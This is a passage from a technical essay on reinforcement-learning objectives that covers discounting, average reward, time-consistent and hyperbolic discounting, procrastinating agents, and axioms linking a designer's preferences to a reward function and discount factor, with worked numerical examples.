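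This works because the agent can change course later. If its first choice were permanent, it would choose left, because it would calculate a return of about 1.05 for going left forever and 0.13 for going right, and it would get half the reward it could have had. An agent with a constant γ of 0.95 would have gone right from the start. Hutter stresses that the real world contains irreversible losses, such as losing an arm, and a young agent's short horizon makes them harder to avoid. The designer also still has to choose an exponent, and using 1.5 instead of 2 makes the agent look three times as far ahead at every age. Legg and Hutter eventually preferred to limit the total reward an environment can give, which makes discounting unnecessary.

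### Does discounting define an objective?

Naik and colleagues raise a more basic objection to discounting in continuing tasks. A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. An agent that can store a separate choice for each state can always represent such a policy. A large system can't store that much, so it uses a function approximator, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. The optimal policy is usually not among them, and the definition doesn't determine which of the others is best.

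Suppose a network can't distinguish two states and must take the same action in both. One action has a discounted return of 10 from the first state and 2 from the second, while the other has a return of 5 from each. Neither action is better from both states. The first action has the higher weighted average return only if the first state gets more than 3/8 of the weight, and the discount factor γ doesn't determine that weight.

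A natural way to score a policy is to average its discounted return over states, weighting each state by how much time the agent spends in it. The discount factor γ then has no effect on how policies rank. Each reward counts fully in the return from the step at which it arrives, γ times in the return from the step before, γ² times in the one before that, and so on, so its weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The average discounted return is therefore the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the same for every policy.

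Ordinary algorithms don't necessarily maximise average reward. Q-learning chooses the action with the higher discounted return from the current state, so with γ at 0.8 it goes left. But according to *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), methods that adjust a policy directly typically optimise average reward, and discounting only makes their estimates less noisy. Setting γ to 0.8 may therefore change the objective or merely tune the training, depending on the algorithm.

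One reply is to score each policy by its discounted return from the agent's starting states. This gives every policy a single number, so a best representable policy is well defined. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defends this objective as the more natural one when the aim is to produce a single good policy at the end of a learning period, as in most practical applications. Naik and colleagues had already objected that an agent in a continuing task may never see its starting states again. Both positions seem right for the kinds of task they address.

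A discount can also describe the task itself. Dewanto and Gallagher consider an agent that may be shut down at random. If the chance of shutdown is 1% at every step, whatever the agent does, its expected total reward before shutdown is exactly the discounted sum with γ at 0.99. This gives the designer a reason to choose 0.99, although the two quantities may differ if the agent's actions affect the chance of shutdown.

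The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is too strong, because discounted reward is an optimisation problem once someone specifies how much each state counts. They do show that choosing the rewards and γ is not always enough to fix an objective in the first sense, that of specifying it completely.

### Average reward and agents that never stop learning

Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward instead. Without a discount, the sum of rewards can grow without limit, so an algorithm that maximises the average keeps a running estimate of it and adds up how far each reward is above or below that estimate. On the right-hand route of the two-choice example, the average is 0.4, so the differences are −0.4 four times and then +1.6. These cancel on every lap, so the sum stays finite. The sum also shows which states are better to be in, and *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal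 Difference Learning* (2025) points out that the average alone can't show this.

Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, prove that a version of Q-learning for average reward converges even when actions take different amounts of time. But *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that many fundamental statistical questions about average reward are still open. Discounting remains standard in research on continual learning, where an agent is meant to keep learning throughout its life. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the agent's goal as the expected discounted sum of rewards.

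Average-reward methods usually need an assumption about the environment. A typical one, described in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that the environment is "communicating", meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other. The best achievable average reward is then the same wherever the agent starts. The assumption fails if the agent can permanently lose an arm, because it can't return to the states in which it had one.

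Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reject assumptions of this kind for continual learning because the real world can't be reset. They argue that without resets, nobody can estimate an expected sum of rewards, since that would require running the same life many times. They propose judging an agent in the situations it actually reaches, by comparing its expected discounted return from each step with what it would have got by, for example, following one fixed policy. The discount restarts at each step, so situations late in the agent's life count as much as early ones. The agent passes if its average shortfall approaches zero.

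They concede that this standard can't straightforwardly rank two agents, because each agent's own actions lead to the situations it faces. The standard also shares a weakness with average reward. If an agent loses an arm in its first week, its later performance is compared only with what a one-armed agent could have done, and the first week's shortfall becomes negligible in the long-run average.

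## Rules that make an agent change its plans

In the two-choice example, an agent that weights the reward at step i by 1/i² goes left twice and then always right. At step 1 it already plans to switch at step 11, so the switch is not a change of plan. Other rules do make an agent abandon its plans, even when nothing unexpected has happened.

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they prefer the $100. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this example to introduce time consistency. A rule is time-consistent if the plan that is best under it now is still best when later steps arrive.

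Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. It gives a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where a larger κ means more impatience. With κ at 1, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 at the start and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. The two are equal when the $100 is nine days away, and after that the agent prefers the $100. Geometric discounting multiplies a reward's value by a constant γ for each day of delay, so the agent prefers the same reward at every distance, the $110 if γ is above 0.909 and the $100 if γ is below it.

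### Which weights keep an agent to its plan

Let w(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The usual model lets this weight depend only on the delay, t − k. Lattimore and Hutter also let it depend on the agent's age, k.

Their main theorem is that a rule of this kind is time-consistent exactly when the weights at every age are a rescaling of the first weights. For every k there must be a number αₖ > 0 such that

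w(k, t) = αₖ w(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

One half of the proof is that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), a later version of the work, proves the other half. If the weights at step k are not a rescaling of the first weights, then some two dates, t₁ and t₂, have a different relative weight at step k than at step 1. (The proof deals separately with weights of zero.) Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. At step 1 it prefers the earlier reward if r is above w(1, t₂)/w(1, t₁), and at step k it does so if r is above w(k, t₂)/w(k, t₁). If r lies between these two thresholds, the agent plans to take one reward and then takes the other. In the dollar example, r is 100/110, or 0.909,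 and with κ at 1 the threshold falls from 31/32 at the start to 1/2 on day 30.

| Rule | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | Yes |
| Geometric | γ to the power t | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 before step m, then 0 | Yes |
| Power | 1/t to the power β, with β above 1 | Yes |
| Fixed lookahead | 1 if t − k is less than H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |

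A designer can make any set of weights time-consistent by attaching them to dates instead of delays. If the agent in the dollar example keeps using the hyperbolic weights from day 0, then on day 30 it still compares 100/31 with 110/32 and waits for the $110. Hyperbolic discounting causes reversals only if the agent recalculates the weights from the present at every step.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already distinguished the effect of a date from the effect of its delay. He might value champagne on 26 September more highly because the day is close or because it is his birthday. Only the effect of closeness changes as the day approaches. Strotz proved that a discount that depends only on delay is time-consistent only if it is geometric.

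His result follows from the theorem. If the weight depends only on delay, we can write w(k, t) as f(t − k). For k = 2, the theorem requires f(t − 2) = αf(t − 1) for every t from 2 onwards. This gives f(1) = f(0)/α and f(2) = f(0)/α², and each further step of delay divides the weight by α again. With γ = 1/α, this is geometric discounting, or a plain sum if α is 1.

An agent that doesn't keep track of its age can only weight rewards by delay. If its designer wants a time-consistent weighted sum, they can choose only the value of γ. Keeping track of age allows many more rules, although some theoretical results cover only part of them. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI*, a 2026 paper on agents for a very wide range of environments, extends its results to time-consistent weights that decay faster than a geometric sequence, which excludes 1/i².

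An agent whose discount factor γ varies with time may or may not stick to its plans. With the varying discount factors of Bowling and colleagues, it does, because the passage of time rescales the weights on all remaining rewards equally. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* instead studies an agent that applies its current factor to its whole future, which can make it change its plans. Suppose the factor is 0.9 at step 1 and 0.5 afterwards, and the agent can choose a reward of 1 at step 2 or 1.5 at step 3. At step 1 these are worth 0.9 and 1.215, so it plans to wait. At step 2 they are worth 1 and 0.75, so it takes the reward of 1.

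The way an objective treats chance can also cause inconsistency. Bowling and colleagues' agent, which is penalised for variance, plans to choose a second reward opposite to its random first one. If the first reward is 1 and the agent then recalculates, it abandons this plan, because there is no uncertainty left to penalise and a second reward of 1 gives a return of 2 instead of 1. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) lists objectives that combine mean and variance among the classical examples of inconsistency.

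### An agent that postpones forever

Inconsistent planning can leave an agent with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can take a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. It can take only one of these rewards, and it receives 0 for each step it waits.

Suppose the agent counts only the present reward and the next one, with equal weight. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The next offer is always better, so the agent never takes one and earns nothing. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the last offer it considers is always the best. But an agent with a fixed deadline, which counts rewards only up to step 100, takes 100/101 at that step.

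In Hutter's similar waiting example, no policy was best because every delay improved the result. Here the agent has a best plan at every step, to take the next offer, but it never carries it out.

A geometric discounter stops at a definite time. The table shows the value of each offer to an agent with γ = 0.9, judged at each of the first three steps.

| Offer | Judged at step 1 | Judged at step 2 | Judged at step 3 |
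|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 at step 1 | 0.500 | – | – |
| 2/3 at step 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 | – |
| 3/4 at step 3 | **0.608** | **0.675** | **0.750** |
| 4/5 at step 4 | 0.583 | 0.648 | 0.720 |
| 5/6 at step 5 | 0.547 | 0.608 | 0.675 |

The agent plans from the start to take 3/4 at step 3, and it does. In general, such an agent takes the first offer whose denominator is larger than the square root of its effective horizon. When γ is 0.9, the horizon is 10 and its square root is about 3.2, so the agent takes the offer with denominator 4.

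An inconsistent rule doesn't always make an agent change its plans. A hyperbolic discounter with κ at 0.1 also plans to take the third offer and then takes it. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, yet serious inconsistency seems rare in them. They presume this is because the rewards in most strategic games aren't arranged like the offers in their example.

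### What an agent can do if it foresees the problem

Strotz described two strategies for a person who knows that his preferences will shift. One is precommitment, which means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. His paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks to be tied up and kept tied even if he begs for release. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Lattimore and Hutter's example is a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning to avoid temptation in the evening. A program could commit by rewriting its own weights.

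Strotz thought people would commit more often if they were not uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes them willing to give something up to keep their options open. His other strategy, consistent planning, is to find the best plan among those one will actually follow.

Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses the action at its step and judges the whole sequence of rewards by that step's weights. In their example, the step 1 weights for the first three rewards are 2, 1 and 2, and the step 2 weights for the second and third rewards are 3 and 1. The agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and get nothing afterwards, or it can take 1 and then choose between getting 3 at step 2 and getting 1 at step 2 followed by 3 at step 3.

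| Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | **9** | 6 |

At step 1 the best plan is the one with rewards of 1, 1 and 3. An agent that doesn't foresee its change of preference starts on this plan, switches at step 2, and ends up with a value of 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees the change works backwards from the last choice, sees that it won't follow the plan, and takes the reward of 4 instead, for a value of 8. If it could commit to the plan at step 1, it would get 9.

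Committing raises the value under the step 1 weights but lowers it from 9 to 6 under the step 2 weights. Strotz thought it unclear which weights should count, since a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". A designer who chooses an inconsistent rule has the same problem, because the rule gives a separate objective for every step and the designer still has to decide which one the agent should pursue. The choice hardly matters in the endless-postponement example, because at every step the agent would rather take the next offer than never take any.

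A solution to the game is a policy that no player gains by departing from at its own step, as long as all the others follow it. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists in their setting, but there may be several. In the postponement example, the agent with a two-step lookahead has exactly two. In one, it accepts offers only at odd steps and gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it accepts only at even steps and gets 2/3 at step 2. Either is better than nothing, and at step 1 the agent would prefer the second. In general, however, how to choose between equilibria is an open problem, which Lattimore and Hutter count as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

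An agent that plays this game may also reverse its choice between two options when neither of them has changed. Suppose we reduce the tempting reward of 3 at step 2 to 1. The agent will now keep to its original plan at step 2, so at step 1 it chooses the path with rewards of 1, 1 and 3 instead of taking the 4. Both options were available before, with the same rewards. If chance decides which version of the environment the agent faces, no fixed set of weights can produce both choices.

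*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* calls the game between an agent's successive selves the standard approach today. Training an agent to find an equilibrium of this game by trial and error is harder. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress in continuous time as very limited, because almost all such learning methods assume time-consistent preferences.

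### Rules that are nearly consistent

Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in the weights, can't do much damage. To show this, Lattimore and Hutter compare the agent's weights at each step k with its weights at the next step. They take the size of the difference for every future reward and add these up to get a number, Δₖ. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

loss ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁.

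The loss is how much worse the agent does, by the weights of step 1, than if it had kept to its first plan. Step t is late enough that all rewards from then on are worth at most ε by those weights.

This matters for any agent that can calculate only a limited distance ahead. Suppose an agent uses geometric weights with γ = 0.9, so that the return can't exceed 10, and ignores everything beyond a certain number of steps. Its loss is at most about 0.05 if it looks 50 steps ahead, but the bound rises to more than 2 if it looks only 10 steps ahead. For the agent that postpones forever, the bound is 2, the largest return possible over its two-step lookahead, so the bound guarantees nothing. Lattimore and Hutter also construct environments in which the loss comes close to the bound, so a much better guarantee isn't possible in general.

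### Simulations and Atari games

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several of these rules in a small simulation. The agent knew its environment exactly and planned by approximate search. It could take a reward of 4 immediately or follow a six-step path to a reward of 1,000.

The geometric discounter never changed its plan. Over 200 steps it collected a total reward of 792 when γ was 0.4 or less and 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or more. The power discounter, whose horizon grows with age, took small rewards for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to the path to the reward of 1,000, also without changing its plan. The hyperbolic discounter with κ at 1.8 planned at every step to take one more small reward and then set out for the 1,000, but it never set out. Lamont and colleagues call this "eternally procrastinating".

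These results broadly fit the theory, but the numbers don't match the stated formulas. With κ at 1.8, a reward of 1,000 on the sixth step should be worth about 100, compared with about 8 for six small rewards, so the agent should have set out at once. The agent also became far-sighted when κ rose above 1.8, although a larger κ should make it more impatient. The simulation therefore shows what procrastination looks like in an agent but is poor evidence that hyperbolic discounting caused it.

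In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) ran a much larger test on 50 Atari games. They built on an earlier method by Fedus and colleagues that derives hyperbolic discounting from geometric discounting. When κ is 1, the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + d) equals the average of γ^d over all values of γ between 0 and 1. An agent can therefore learn its expected return under several values of γ (ten in these experiments) and combine the results.

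The earlier method combines different discount factors γ in the same proportions at every step, so it applies hyperbolic discounting afresh from each new present. Moghimi and colleagues multiply each proportion by its γ raised to the number of steps since the episode began, then rescale the proportions to add up to 1. Larger values of γ gradually dominate, and the agent becomes more patient. The weight on a reward then depends on when in the episode it arrives, so the agent keeps the objective it had at the start, but it has to track how many steps have passed.

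Each agent trained on 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, with three random seeds per game. The table compares the time-consistent agent with four others.

| Compared with | Has a clock? | Games in which the consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent hyperbolic agent | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Inconsistent hyperbolic agent with a clock | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
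| Agent that learns ten values of γ but acts on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Geometric agent with γ at 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

Moghimi and colleagues conclude that time consistency improves performance. The comparison between the two agents with clocks supports this best, although the median improvement is less than half of that without clocks. But those two agents also differ in how far ahead they look. The consistent agent becomes more patient during an episode, while the inconsistent one stays as impatient as it started. Since the scores measured the rewards collected in the game, not the hyperbolic return, greater patience could have produced some of the gain. A fairer test would also include a far-sighted geometric agent with a clock, which is time-consistent too.

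## Whether a designer's preferences determine the rule

A designer who insists on time consistency can still choose any discount factor γ from 0 to 1, and that choice can decide whether Legg and Hutter's steady agent or their explorer does better. Bowling and colleagues argue that the designer's preferences can determine γ. They prove that if those preferences satisfy five axioms, some reward function and discount factor match them exactly, and both are unique apart from the unit of reward.

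### Four axioms about gambles

The argument starts from a designer who can compare gambles over histories, such as an even chance of one history or another. A ranking of single histories would not be enough, because it doesn't show how much better one history is than another. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate might or might not swap a banana for an even chance of an apple or chocolate, depending on how much better they find the apple. Comparing gambles also lets the designer compare policies, because a policy in a known environment gives each history a probability.

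Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. If an apple beats a banana, an even chance of an apple or chocolate beats an even chance of a banana or chocolate.
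- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the designer's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some utility function u scores every history so that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. The score's zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but the preferences determine the rest. The axioms therefore settle one of the designer's three choices, how to treat chance, in favour of expected value.

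In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) doubts that preferences over histories obey independence, because people often judge a history partly by what else could have happened. For example, winning nothing may seem worse to a player who turned down a sure 40 cents. Pitis instead starts from preferences over what may happen from now on.

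The four axioms leave the aggregation rule open, since u could be the total, the maximum or the median of some rewards. Nägele and colleagues' conversion sets each step's reward to the change in u. This would turn any of these rules into a plain sum, but the new reward can depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues need another axiom to get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

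### The fifth axiom

They call it temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step, meaning an observation and an action, and let t·A be the gamble A with that step added at the front. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A,

where ~ means that the designer is indifferent. If γ(t) is 0.5, this becomes

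⅔ (t·A) + ⅓ B ~ ⅔ (t·B) + ⅓ A.

Suppose A is the better future. The left side offers a two-thirds chance of A after a delay and a one-third chance of B at once. The right side offers a two-thirds chance of B after a delay and a one-third chance of A at once. The delay, step t, is equally likely on both sides, so its own value cancels out. The designer is indifferent between the two sides even though the left gives A twice as often, so the delay must halve the importance of getting A instead of B. For example, if t is worth 1, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, both sides are worth 5.33.

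If γ(t) is 1, the probabilities are equal and the designer doesn't mind which future the step delays. The axiom is demanding because the same γ(t) has to work for every pair of futures.

Bowling and colleagues' theorem is that all five axioms hold exactly when some utility function with the properties above also satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The proof that the axioms lead to this formula is short:

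1. The first four axioms give a utility function u. Set its zero so that the empty history has a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone.
2. In temporal γ-indifference, let A be the history h and B the empty history. Equal utility on both sides means that u(t·h)/(1+γ(t)) = r(t)/(1+γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1+γ(t)).
3. Multiplying by 1+γ(t) gives the formula.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. Bowling and colleagues used this broad version of a cumulative sum to interpret the reward hypothesis. The designer no longer chooses the weights, because the break-even gambles determine them. Ordinary discounting requires γ(t) to be the same at every step. Pitis argued in 2019 that this is too restrictive for some rational preferences. Tasks with episodes are a simple example, since γ(t) has to fall to 0 when an episode ends.

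### Which rules pass

Under the theorem, adding a step at the front must multiply the gap between any two futures by the same factor, γ(t). Suppose the designer cares about the maximum reward, and step t has a reward of 5. Futures worth 3 and 1 are both worth 5 once that step is added, so γ(t) must be 0. But futures worth 7 and 6 keep their gap of 1, so γ(t) must also be 1, which is impossible. Rescaling u cannot help, because only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

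| Rule | What an added first step does to the gap between two futures | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Leaves it unchanged | Yes, with γ = 1 |
| Discounted sum | Multiplies it by γ | Yes |
| Maximum | Can leave it unchanged or remove it | No |
| Minimum | Can leave it unchanged or remove it | No |
| Mean | Halves it for one-step futures, multiplies it by 0.9 for nine-step futures | No |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | Halves it if the futures differ in their first reward, multiplies it by ⅔ if they differ in their second | No |

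Whether a rule passes depends on what the observation at each step includes. If it includes the date, the weights 1/i² pass, because γ(t) can then depend on the date and equal (i/(i+1))² at step i. If it includes the highest reward so far, the maximum passes, because the conversion of Nägele and colleagues turns it into a sum of improvements. Bowling and colleagues allow for this, since their designer may observe more than the agent does.

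However, a designer who can write the date into the rewards can express one goal with many values of γ. For example, rewards of 1, 1 and 1 with γ at 0.5 have the same return as rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with no discounting. To distinguish these values of γ, the designer would need preferences between histories that start on different dates, but the agent never faces such a choice in a single run. So preferences determine γ only if the reward for a step can't depend on when it happens.

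### A simpler axiom

Temporal γ-indifference is hard to check by introspection. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used a more intuitive axiom, memorylessness, which requires that the past never affects which of two futures is better. Together with the first four axioms, memorylessness implies that every step has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues show that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may also exceed 1.

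Memorylessness doesn't lead to a plain sum. Suppose an agent first chooses between a reward of 2 with a multiplier of 0.1 on later reward and a reward of 1 with a multiplier of 1, and then between rewards of 5 and 4. Taking the higher reward both times gives 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, while taking the lower reward both times gives 1 + 4 = 5. Maximizing this total could be a sensible goal if, for example, the first option has a 90% chance of ending the run. To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, which implies that the designer can judge each part of a history separately from the rest.

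### Values without a common scale

Completeness may be the hardest axiom for a real designer to satisfy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some values can't be compared in the abstract. A stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. The same may be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

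A designer can lack a preference between two histories without being indifferent. An indifferent designer should prefer either history once it improves slightly, so a designer who still has no preference after the improvement was not indifferent. Bowling and colleagues accept this distinction and mention work by Robert Aumann that drops completeness, but their theorem requires completeness.

An incomplete set of preferences can leave γ open even if those preferences are consistent with the other axioms. Suppose a designer is sure only that a reward of 1 is better now than later, and that a reward of 1 in ten steps is better than 0.1 now. Every constant γ between about 0.794 and 1 agrees with both preferences. The designer can adopt any of these values, but choosing one adds a preference to the goal that the designer didn't already have.

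### Hard limits

Bowling and colleagues imagine a designer of a self-driving taxi who cares about safety, punctuality and energy use. Such a designer might prefer a firm limit to a trade-off, for example that the taxi should carry as many passengers as possible while keeping its expected energy use at or below 10 units.

| Plan | Expected passengers | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
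| B | 30 | 20 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of A or staying parked | 5 | 5 |
| Even chance of B or staying parked | 15 | 10 |

The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. If each is mixed with an even chance of staying parked, both mixtures are within the limit, and the designer prefers the one with B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and conclude that constrained objectives do not always count as goals in their sense.

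Bowling and colleagues support this with a weaker principle: what the agent should do after some history can't depend on alternatives that didn't occur. The taxi's designer violates this too. If the coin selects plan B, staying parked is no longer possible, so B now breaks the limit and the taxi should switch to A. They think this principle is much harder to reject than independence. That seems right for a single taxi. A designer with 1,000 taxis and 10,000 units of energy might well send half of them out on plan B, but that allocation uses exactly 10,000 units and needs no gamble.

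A designer's preferences can also violate only continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. This violates continuity because no mixture of that outcome with a good one is exactly as good as a mediocre one. Building on a 1954 result by Melvin Hausner, they show that a designer with these preferences needs two numbers, the probability of avoiding the disaster and an expected utility that only breaks ties.

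Even so, giving up continuity mostly affects what the designer scores and hardly changes the aggregation rule. If preferences among safe outcomes satisfy temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ, reward is still a discounted sum along histories that avoid the disaster, and the disaster counts the same no matter how late it comes.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-off may be less common in practice. Taken literally, the rule would keep a taxi parked if driving added a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal crash. A designer who would accept a one-in-a-million chance for a trip worth 1, but not a one-in-100,000 chance, is giving the crash a finite penalty between about 100,000 and a million.

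### Aversion to risk

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* says that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and cites a puzzle Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

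Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of this kind by separating people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. Their theorem covers only goals that someone can state rationally. Evidence about behaviour therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but the theorem can't show that people's actual goals fit the axioms.

They explain their own example differently. In it, an agent loses score for variance in its return, so it chooses a second reward opposite to its random first one. They trace the problem to a failure of temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the first reward to the state. But the example also violates independence. The designer prefers a certain return of 2 to a certain return of 1. If each is mixed with an even chance of a return of 1, the first becomes a gamble with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while the second is still a certain 1. If the penalty is more than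 2 points per unit of variance, the designer now prefers the second. Adding the first reward to the state allows a reward function that gives a bonus for choosing the opposite, which makes the designer's preferred policy optimal. But no reward function, even one that depends on the whole history, can reproduce the designer's full ranking of gambles by expected return.

Other cautious designers satisfy independence. Suppose one values a total of x dollars at √x. This designer prefers a sure $5 to an even chance of $16 or nothing, because the expected value of √x is 2.24 for the sure $5 and 2 for the gamble. If the agent has already earned $9, the designer prefers the gamble, which now has an expected value of 4 against 3.74. The preference depends on what the agent has already earned, so memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference both fail.

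If the designer instead values a total of x dollars at 1 − 1/2ˣ, all five axioms hold. A step that pays $1 then has r(t) = ½ and γ(t) = ½, and a step that pays nothing has r(t) = 0 and γ(t) = 1. Two payments of $1 are worth ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, which matches 1 − 1/2². The discount here comes from caution, not impatience, since waiting does not lower the value.

### Goals that describe behaviour

Many designers know which behaviour they would accept but have no view on gambles. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. They give two examples, each with two states and two actions, where no Markov reward does this.

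In one example, the agent never reaches the right-hand state if it takes action 2 in the left-hand state. The designer accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and would take action 1 on the right. A policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same history, so both policies get the same return under every reward function. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case because their designer has preferences only about histories. This seems reasonable, since the two policies always behave the same way.

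In the other, the designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. If "1 on the left, 2 on the right" and "2 on the left, 1 on the right" are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action are also optimal. The designer's preference on the right depends on what the agent did on the left, which violates temporal γ-indifference. A task such as "keep moving in one direction, whichever it is" has the same problem on a grid. An agent can learn such a task from a suitable reward if its state includes its earlier choice.

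Abel and colleagues also generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function, and sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one. They also prove that some tasks have no matching reward function even if the designer can choose γ.

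If a designer wants one particular policy that needs no memory, some reward function always makes it optimal, although policies that differ from it only in states the agent never reaches will tie with it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the designer can give a reward of 1 for the action this policy would take and −1 for any other. This works for every discount factor γ, and also if the agent maximises its mean or minimum reward. A preference for one such policy therefore doesn't determine the aggregation rule.

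### Several objectives with different discount factors

A combination of a designer's objectives may violate the axioms even if each objective satisfies them. Pitis illustrates this with the "Procrastinator's Peril", in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

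| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which has the lowest value in the table.

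The economist John Harsanyi proved that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant, if two conditions hold. Each objective and the combination must satisfy the four axioms about gambles, and any two gambles that are equally good under every objective must also be equally good under the combination.

Pitis proves that no combination of this kind can be time-consistent for every set of objectives if the reward must be Markov. If two futures are equally good for work but differ by 1 for play, delaying both by a day reduces the gap to 0.5, so the combined discount factor must be 0.5. If two futures are equally good for play but differ by 1 for work, the same delay reduces the gap to 0.9, so the factor must be 0.9. These requirements conflict unless the two objectives have the same discount factor. The proof assumes that both objectives carry some weight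 and that enough distinct policies exist to construct such futures.

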